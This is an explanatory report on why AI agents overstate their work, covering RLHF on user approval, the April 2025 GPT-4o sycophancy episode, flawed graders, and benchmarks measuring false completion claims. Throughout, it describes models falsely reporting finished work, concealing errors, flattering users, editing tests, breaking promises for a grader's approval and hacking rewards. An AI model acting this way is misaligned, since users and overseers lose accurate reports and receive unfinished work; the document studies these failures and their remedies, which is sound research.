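Suppose users compare two reports on the same unfinished review. One reads "I reviewed all 80 files" and the other reads "I reviewed 11 files and have not looked at the other 69." Users who don't check the work choose the first report 80% of the time, and those who check always choose the second. If 10% of users check, they choose the false report in 72% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.94 points higher. Users choose the honest report more often only if more than 37.5% of them check.

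Training can also magnify the preference. The model learns to produce whichever report scores higher, so a 72% preference among users could lead it to make the false claim almost every time. Companies combine user approval with other rewards. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe. A reward for correctness could cancel out the 0.94 points if its grader looked at the work.

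Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Stuart Russell, who told Fortune about the 80 files, is a co-author. In their model, an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever seems better on average. They proved that RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best behaviour.

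In one of their examples, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computing. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, any error appears in the log, but the agent can also add a short command that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers are installed, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

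The table uses their values for each outcome, with a penalty of 5 for hiding a failure. It assumes that an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

| What happens | Real value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both work | 11 | 11 |
| Agent installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −1 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
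| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −9 | −1 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome but looks better than a visible one, so the agent learns in training to hide errors unless the evaluator's suspicion rises above 50%. If the evaluator sets no penalty for concealment itself, the agent benefits from hiding errors at any level of suspicion below 100%. Suspicion also hurts the honest agent that stopped after the drivers, because the evaluator now values its work at −1 instead of 1.

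Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when the same work always produces the same log. If RLHF, even with unlimited feedback, settles on behaviour that is worse than the best behaviour but looks better to the evaluator, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent leads the evaluator to overestimate the work more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, the agent sacrifices real performance so that the evaluator doesn't underestimate the work, for example by filling a log with unwanted detail to prove that it installed a package.

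In the theorem, the evaluator's evidence depends only on the work, so the agent cannot simply tell the evaluator that the job went well. The result therefore fits omissions better than overclaims. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the evaluator is optimistic enough when the log shows no message, RLHF trains the agent to skip the second package, since an attempt might produce a visible error. This is much like stopping at file 11 and not mentioning the rest.

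Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for what the evaluator couldn't see. In three of four small simulations, the correction led the agent to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had not. But it requires knowing what evaluators believe about work they haven't seen, and a company would have to guess this for real users.

### Answers that look right in three minutes

People can also misjudge work they can see in full if they have too little time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. It used two small models from 2023, so its figures don't describe current products.

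The first model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, which was too short to read a passage properly. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. They then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the model's answers from before and after training.

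The second model wrote short programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code. There were too few human judgements to build a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on how the students tested programs. In a pilot study the students had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its task.

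After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged the work and how often they approved incorrect work.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong work approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
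| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They earned bonuses for correct verdicts, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or make it up, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

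The programming result is more relevant to coding agents, since a program that passes a user's quick tests but fails on other inputs is unfinished work that looks finished. But the models did not describe what they had done, so the experiment contains no false reports of completion. The reward for the programs also came from an automatic check, which matched the students' judgements almost as well as the students matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

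### A booking that failed

Williams and colleagues studied a case closer to a false report of finished work. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the approval of simulated users. In one of their four scenarios, a user asks for help booking something, such as a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see.

In each round of training, the model held conversations with another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which played the users and rated the replies. The highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations became training data for the next round. The booking scenario had 12,800 different starting points. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. The model had no instructions to conceal errors, but its replies varied at random, and those that concealed the error got better ratings.

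The model had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it began telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other conversations, it ignored the error and kept asking for details.

Telling a user that a failed booking succeeded is both an overclaim and a false success. The experiment shows that user approval alone can teach a model to make such a claim when users can't see the work and dislike hearing about failure. It doesn't show how common such users are, because a language model played all of them.

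The simulated user's ratings also came too early. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, perhaps at the airport a month later, but a thumbs-up given seconds after the report cannot reflect that.

Williams and colleagues also tested conversations resembling therapy, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. In the booking scenario, the model did not need to pick out gullible users, because no user could see the tool's error.

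The obvious remedies worked poorly across the scenarios. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

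### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

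OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had looked good separately, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

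The release process missed the problem too. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Several candidate versions of ChatGPT reached the A/B test, and one known internally as HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it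 anyway.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, a reward added in the next update can't fully explain the sycophancy.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), first published in the Wall Street Journal. According to excerpts that the blogger ziyunli posted under the same title, ChatGPT was showing users such comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices became popular without improving much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method for later updates,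 although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

### Return visits

The reporting also shows how engagement became a measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues didn't see why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

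OpenAI's defence is that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, and return visits give users more time than thumbs ratings do to discover a failure. A programmer whose agent keeps falsely claiming to have fixed bugs may well stop using it within a week. But someone who asks ChatGPT to book a flight for next month could return every day until the trip without learning that the booking failed, and would count as a satisfied user in a two-week test.

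In its first statement about the rollback, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

There is good evidence that return visits influenced the choice of HH, and that ratings and comparisons went into training. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on return visits. The distinction matters because an A/B test can only choose between versions that engineers have already built, while training on approval can produce behaviour that none of the earlier versions had.

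### Does approval reward false reports as well as flattery?

Very little of this evidence concerns task completion. The GPT-4o case is about flattery and emotional validation, and most of Wen and colleagues' experiment is about persuasive wrong answers. Lang and colleagues discuss unfinished work, but through mathematics and tiny simulations. The booking scenario is the only case here in which a language model trained on approval falsely reported doing a job.

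Sycophancy and overclaiming are also different behaviours. Smyth and colleagues note that a sycophantic model repeats a view the user has expressed, while their own prompts expressed no view. The agent that claimed to have read 240 proofs wasn't agreeing with anybody. But someone who asks for 240 proofs to be checked would like to hear that the job is done, and the same ratings that train a model to agree with users could also train it to give them good news.

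Approval could reward false reports even more than it rewards flattery, because a user can judge whether a soggy cereal café is a good idea but can't see that 69 files were never opened. But unfinished code tends to break, while the user may never notice any harm from flattery. OpenAI says ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Companies that sell agents for work also need those agents to do the work. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that automating tasks loses its value if agents put pleasing the user ahead of doing the job properly.

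How much user approval rewards overstatement depends largely on whether people prefer a confident false report to an honest partial one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update cites research in which well-written sycophantic replies beat correct ones a non-negligible fraction of the time. Honesty is at a greater disadvantage in that comparison than in one between a false and an honest report on 80 files, because a correct answer may only tell users that they are wrong, whereas an honest partial report tells them which files still need attention.

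A direct test would show people both reports on the same unfinished review, first without the transcript and then with it. The first result would replace the invented 80% in the example above. The difference between the two results would show how much of the false report's appeal depends on people not seeing the transcript.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released HH, in its Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024 on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists honesty and transparency among the Model Spec's principles. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the company's aim for its models to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

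The rule had little effect on the release because no test in the process measured whether the model followed it, while the A/B test measured in detail how much users liked the model. OpenAI had evaluated hallucination and deception before, but mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and poor reliability as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. Its position on engagement is looser. The company told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement", which allows it to count return visits as a sign of success.

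An agent that falsely reports that it has finished its work is both deceptive and unreliable in the ordinary sense, so the promise should cover it. But expert testers might not catch this just by talking to the agent, which is how they noticed HH's flattery. They could chat with an overclaiming agent for hours and find its reports excellent unless they also read the transcripts.

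## How automated grading teaches models to look finished

A model can learn to overstate its work without user ratings. In reinforcement learning for coding and other agent work, the grader is usually a program or another model. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, training rewards both. This is the main alternative to a commercial explanation, because it could happen in a laboratory that sells nothing.

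### One training episode

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to review code. The developer puts 80 files in an isolated environment and asks the agent to review every one. Another model then grades the agent's final report against a marking scheme and returns a single score between 0 and 1.

The training program then compares that score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. If the attempt scored above average, the program makes everything the agent wrote in it slightly more likely in future, from the first tool call to the last sentence of the report. The program has no information about which parts earned the score, so it reinforces a false claim along with any good work that came before it.

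Suppose the marking scheme gives up to 0.6 for the bugs in the report and up to 0.4 for covering the whole request. The grader sees only the report. The agent makes four attempts. In one, it runs out of context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) before writing a report.

| Attempt | Bugs | Coverage | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 11 files and admits it | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
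| Opens 11 files and claims 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.19 |
| Opens all 80 and reports on them | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.49 |
| Tries to open all 80 and runs out of room | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

The honest partial report scores half as much as the false one for the same work. A complete review scores best, but attempts succeed only half the time, so they average 0.50. Stopping at file 11 and claiming to have reviewed the rest scores 0.70 every time, so training on these scores would teach the agent to stop early and hide that it had.

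If the agent could complete the full review more than 70% of the time, doing the work would earn a higher average score than faking it. By this reasoning, overstatement should be most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

### When training never tests the report

A model can also learn to make false reports even if its grader has never rewarded one. Suppose every training task has only five files, and the model always reads all five and ends its report with "I reviewed all the files." The sentence is true each time, so the grader correctly rewards it. But the model may have learned to end reviews with that sentence without learning to check whether it is true. If it is later given 80 files and stops after 11, it may still say it reviewed them all.

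*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example of this kind of error from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right, which had always led to the coin.

The two causes need different repairs. If graders have been rewarding false reports, the developer has to fix the graders, because more training with the same flaw will make the problem worse. If training never separated the report from the work, the graders may be fine, but the developer needs to add tasks that the agent often fails to finish, so that its usual claim of success is sometimes false and loses marks. Outsiders can rarely tell which cause applies to a commercial model, because companies publish little about their training tasks.

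### Apparent-success-seeking in Claude

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that Anthropic's models oversold unfinished work, based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a style in which a program can pause one job and continue with another. He also wanted to be able to interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a reasonable plan that included testing. It then wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, added no interruptions and didn't test the new code. The existing tests passed because they were still running the old code.

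The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which hid how little had changed. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again stopped partway without saying so.

Greenblatt suspects that training penalised the model both for changing existing tests, which can be a way of cheating, and for making tests fail. Leaving the old code in use avoided both penalties.

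In another case, Greenblatt had an agent use an existing script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. The report was both a false success and an overclaim, since the errors were in the agent's own transcript.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The models tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily test the result. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, as it might if running over had counted as failure in training. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, mostly, he thinks, because of the extra room. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models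 sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist.

These observations fit the numerical example well, but Greenblatt inferred the cause from the models' behaviour. He describes many of his explanations as guesses and often couldn't tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. He also doesn't know how much of the problem would remain if the graders were perfect.

His use of the models was also unusual. He gave them very difficult work, often outside ordinary software engineering, and left them running unsupervised for long periods. He expects people who work closely with an agent on standard programming tasks to see much less of this behaviour.

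Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers also suggests how a model could fail as a grader. Reviewers sometimes accepted claims about work the agent hadn't done, occasionally even after he had told them to look for that kind of cheating. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. If a developer used such reviewers as graders, training would favour runs that cheated.

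### OpenAI's account of o3 and GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar explanation for false claims by its reasoning models. The company acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. It said models can learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also thought some deception might come from text the models learned from earlier in training.

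The explanation covers coding agents, so it could account for Codex's false claims to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks. But it is general, and OpenAI did not describe a particular grader that o3 had fooled or trace any one false claim to training.

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this "calculator hacking" as reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how training scores the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

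Neither document identifies the flaw. Training may have rewarded the model for using the browser, regardless of what it did with it. Calculator hacking continued at a low rate in later models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in about 11 per 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

### Learning what the grader wants

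Models may also learn a broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect, because a model following the grader behaves the same as one following its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore set up conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

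The researchers took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded completing the task above all else, while the company's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, and gave no examples of AI behaviour for the model to imitate.

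Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one run the researchers picked out, the late version's reasoning first mentioned that OpenAI's leaders treated a broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader would run tests and mark an incomplete task as failed. The model promised never to use the tool, used it, and did not tell the user. In a second test, where the model could fabricate figures in regulatory reports, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences.

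The late version's result comes mostly from the documents about honesty. Before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest, which suggests its honesty depended on what it expected to earn marks.

The researchers found the same trend with choices of no moral significance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. When the conflict was among the other three, the versions' choices changed comparatively little. OpenAI had also found that, as the same training went on, o3 reasoned more about how a task would be graded.

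Evidence from two other models links this tendency to poor grading more directly. Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood trained them on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style shifted when they reversed the grader's supposed preference. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the Redwood training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

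The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Customers never used these versions of o3, which lacked safety training. An agent that breaks a promise in order to complete a task has still completed it, so the main experiment measures willingness to deceive for a grader's approval, not false reports of unfinished work.

If models learn to follow the grader, varied training tasks may help less than they would in the five-file case. A model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will score well on every new task, so training will not penalise this behaviour.

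### Rewarding an admission of failure

One remedy is to reward models for admitting failure. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some coding tasks were too large or needed network access the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed an image the user was asking about.

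OpenAI then measured how often the model's replies misrepresented its reasoning or actions:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. All three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

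A model could also learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it stopped early for no good reason. The 80-file review is long but feasible, and nothing in it is broken. Smyth and colleagues used feasible tasks like this and found that later OpenAI models still often overclaimed.

Rewarding admissions too generously gives a model reason to stop early. In the numerical example, an attempt at the full review earns 0.50 on average and a false claim earns 0.70. An admission would have to score above 0.70 to beat the false claim, but any score above 0.50 would make stopping at file 11 and admitting it more rewarding than trying to finish. Since no score for the admission can discourage both false claims and stopping early, the developer has to lower the score for the false claim, which requires a grader that can detect it.

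### Graders that check the transcript

Suppose the grader also receives the number of files the agent opened, and gives no marks for coverage if the report overstates that number. The false report now scores 0.30, the honest partial report 0.35 and an attempt at the full review 0.50 on average. Training would favour trying to finish, and an agent that stopped early would score slightly higher by admitting it.

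Smyth and colleagues built a similar grader, but used it to measure agents rather than train them. The language model that classified the agents' reports also received a program-generated list of the files each agent had opened. This avoids one of the weaknesses Greenblatt found in AI reviewers, because a persuasive report can't change the list.

For each defect they planted, the researchers also recorded every line an agent would need to see to identify it. A grader could use these records to check whether the agent saw those lines, which is a stricter test than checking whether it opened the file. If the agent saw them but missed the defect, the likely cause is a lack of ability or care.

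This method works best when a program can count the steps in the request. A model that has learned to do what its grader rewards might also learn to satisfy the count without doing the work, for example by printing only one line from every file.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the main answer. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists the requirements its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut raises that score and doesn't affect the main answer's score.

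For instance, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence had only 11 words. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

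In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly fooled the grader, so their scores rose while their accuracy fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed almost every time it had broken its instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that it is usually easier for a model to give a truthful account with evidence than to invent a consistent false one.

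Greenblatt saw a similar pattern in Claude models that had no special training. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. The models may often have the information needed for an honest report but leave it out unless someone asks.

Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept. Most failures to confess happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, so an agent that has lost track of which files it opened may not confess. Confessions also help users only if the product asks for them and shows them, for example by displaying "I opened only 11 files" beside a report in which the agent claims to have opened 80.

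### Who chooses the graders?

Commercial pressure may be partly responsible for poor automated grading, because companies choose the training tasks, build the graders and set the release dates. A company racing a competitor might use a grader that checks only the final report because a better one would take months to build. This is an inference, since neither OpenAI's accounts nor Greenblatt's show that a company knew a grader was rewarding false reports and kept it to save time.

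Greenblatt, giving his impressions as an outsider, describes AI companies as in "a huge rush" and expects this to make their work sloppy. He also thought Anthropic's published descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the models sound better behaved than he found them. He suggested three possible reasons for this: commercial incentives, his unusual tasks, and Anthropic's reliance on its own metrics.

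OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The release is easy to defend because the problem was rare. Better testing might have caught it earlier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues concluded that replaying old conversations with a new model would have revealed the problem before GPT-5.1 came out. But the same method later predicted fewer than 2 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, when the true figure was 35.

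Poor grading can also occur without time pressure. A university laboratory with no launch date would still struggle to build a reliable grader for work that experts can't check quickly, and training a model with an unreliable one could produce the same false reports.

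## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Measured rates of false reporting range from about 6% of simulated customer-service conversations to, for some models, more than 90% of tasks with a missing tool. The tests involved different tasks and measured different kinds of falsehood.

### Reviews that stop early

Smyth and colleagues call their set of file reviews OverclaimBench. They published it in September 2026 with five jobs:

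| Job | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The prompts asked for a short brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review. Every job was feasible, because even the largest took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models.

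Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A file counts as touched if a single line unique to it reached the model or a subagent. Even by this lenient standard, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage at the end, 27.5% did not disclose the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups "misleading", and together these groups make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs.

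Some of the omissions are arguably excusable, because someone asked for a one-page brief on a service's security might search for risky code and not think the unopened files worth mentioning. But the prompts asked about scope, so the agents had an obvious place to mention those files. Even if the omissions are not counted, more than half of the incomplete reviews ended in a false claim.

Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had seen less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had seen nearly all of it. The false claims therefore did not come mostly from agents that had lost track of the last few files.

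Among incomplete reviews, 82.8% were misleading for the proprietary models and 75.0% for the open-weight ones. Individual models ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grouping the results by harness brings out another difference:

| Models and harness | Runs that left a file untouched | Overclaimed | Omitted | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 63% | 65% | 8% | 27% |
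| Four open-weight models in Claude Code | 61% | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models in Codex | 73% | 48% | 45% | 6% |
| Grok-4.6 in Grok Build | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. In Claude Code, agents that hid a gap usually did so with a false claim, whichever company made the model. In Codex, they were almost as likely to stay silent, and Grok usually stayed silent. The harness may therefore affect how an agent hides a gap, but this comparison can't establish that because the GPT, Grok and Gemini models differ from the others in training as well as in harness.

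Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. An agent asked to fix one function would probably do much better than these rates suggest.

### What the unread files contained

The planted defects show whether the gaps mattered. Smyth and colleagues first checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped reporting it once they repaired the file.

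| Type of final report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file touched | 32.4% |
| Gap left undisclosed | 42.0% |
| False claim of full coverage | 58.2% |
| Gap admitted | 76.8% |

Runs in which the agent overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Runs in which the agent admitted to a partial review missed even more, though many of these came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. The main cause of missed defects is unread evidence, not the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received every relevant line, and 1.8% when they had not.

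When an agent falsely claims to have finished a task, the user doesn't find out that it skipped some of the work. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reported a "full read" of about 100 infrastructure files, but it had not opened 22 of them. One of the 22 contained the only planted defect, a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. A user who knew about the 22 files could have checked them or told the agent to read them.

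Agents also missed defects in text they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change, and approved the proof. In these runs it also said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. OverclaimBench's main measure would not catch this claim of line-by-line checking, because the agent did open the file.

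### Sharing the work among subagents

In a separate experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the same five jobs with instructions to either use subagents or work alone. This added 1,200 runs, 600 with each instruction.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that left a file untouched | 342 | 195 |
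| Misleading reports among those incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% and conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. This fairly describes the incomplete reviews. But a user who receives a report doesn't know whether the review behind it was complete, and across all reviews, subagents cut the chance of a misleading report by about a third.

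The reviews that stay incomplete may also be harder to report accurately. If one of six subagents skips four files and returns a confident summary, the main agent has little evidence that anything is missing. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Claims checked against a database

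Most of Advani's data on false success come from tau2-bench, a public test in which one model plays a customer and another handles the customer's request to an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

Models from eight families failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for claims of success, such as "successfully" and "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". The search labelled 616 failures as false claims of success, 753 as honest admissions and 361 as unclear. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

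36% of failures, or about 6% of all conversations, ended in a false success. The share of failures that did so ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its reasoning often included an explanation of why an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

False success accounted for 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the phone company. Only the phone company's simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims to people who can check them, but the comparison includes only one phone company, which differs from the airline in many other ways. Advani offers the explanation only as a hypothesis.

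Advani repeated the exercise on AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, music, payments and shopping. This time, Advani used the agents' own "success" or "fail" records instead of searching for phrases. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status.

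### Confident closings and AI judges

Companies often use a language model to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani asked five such judges to separate false successes from real ones in the tau2-bench conversations. None scored above 0.65 with any prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Giving the judges the full specification of the task, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

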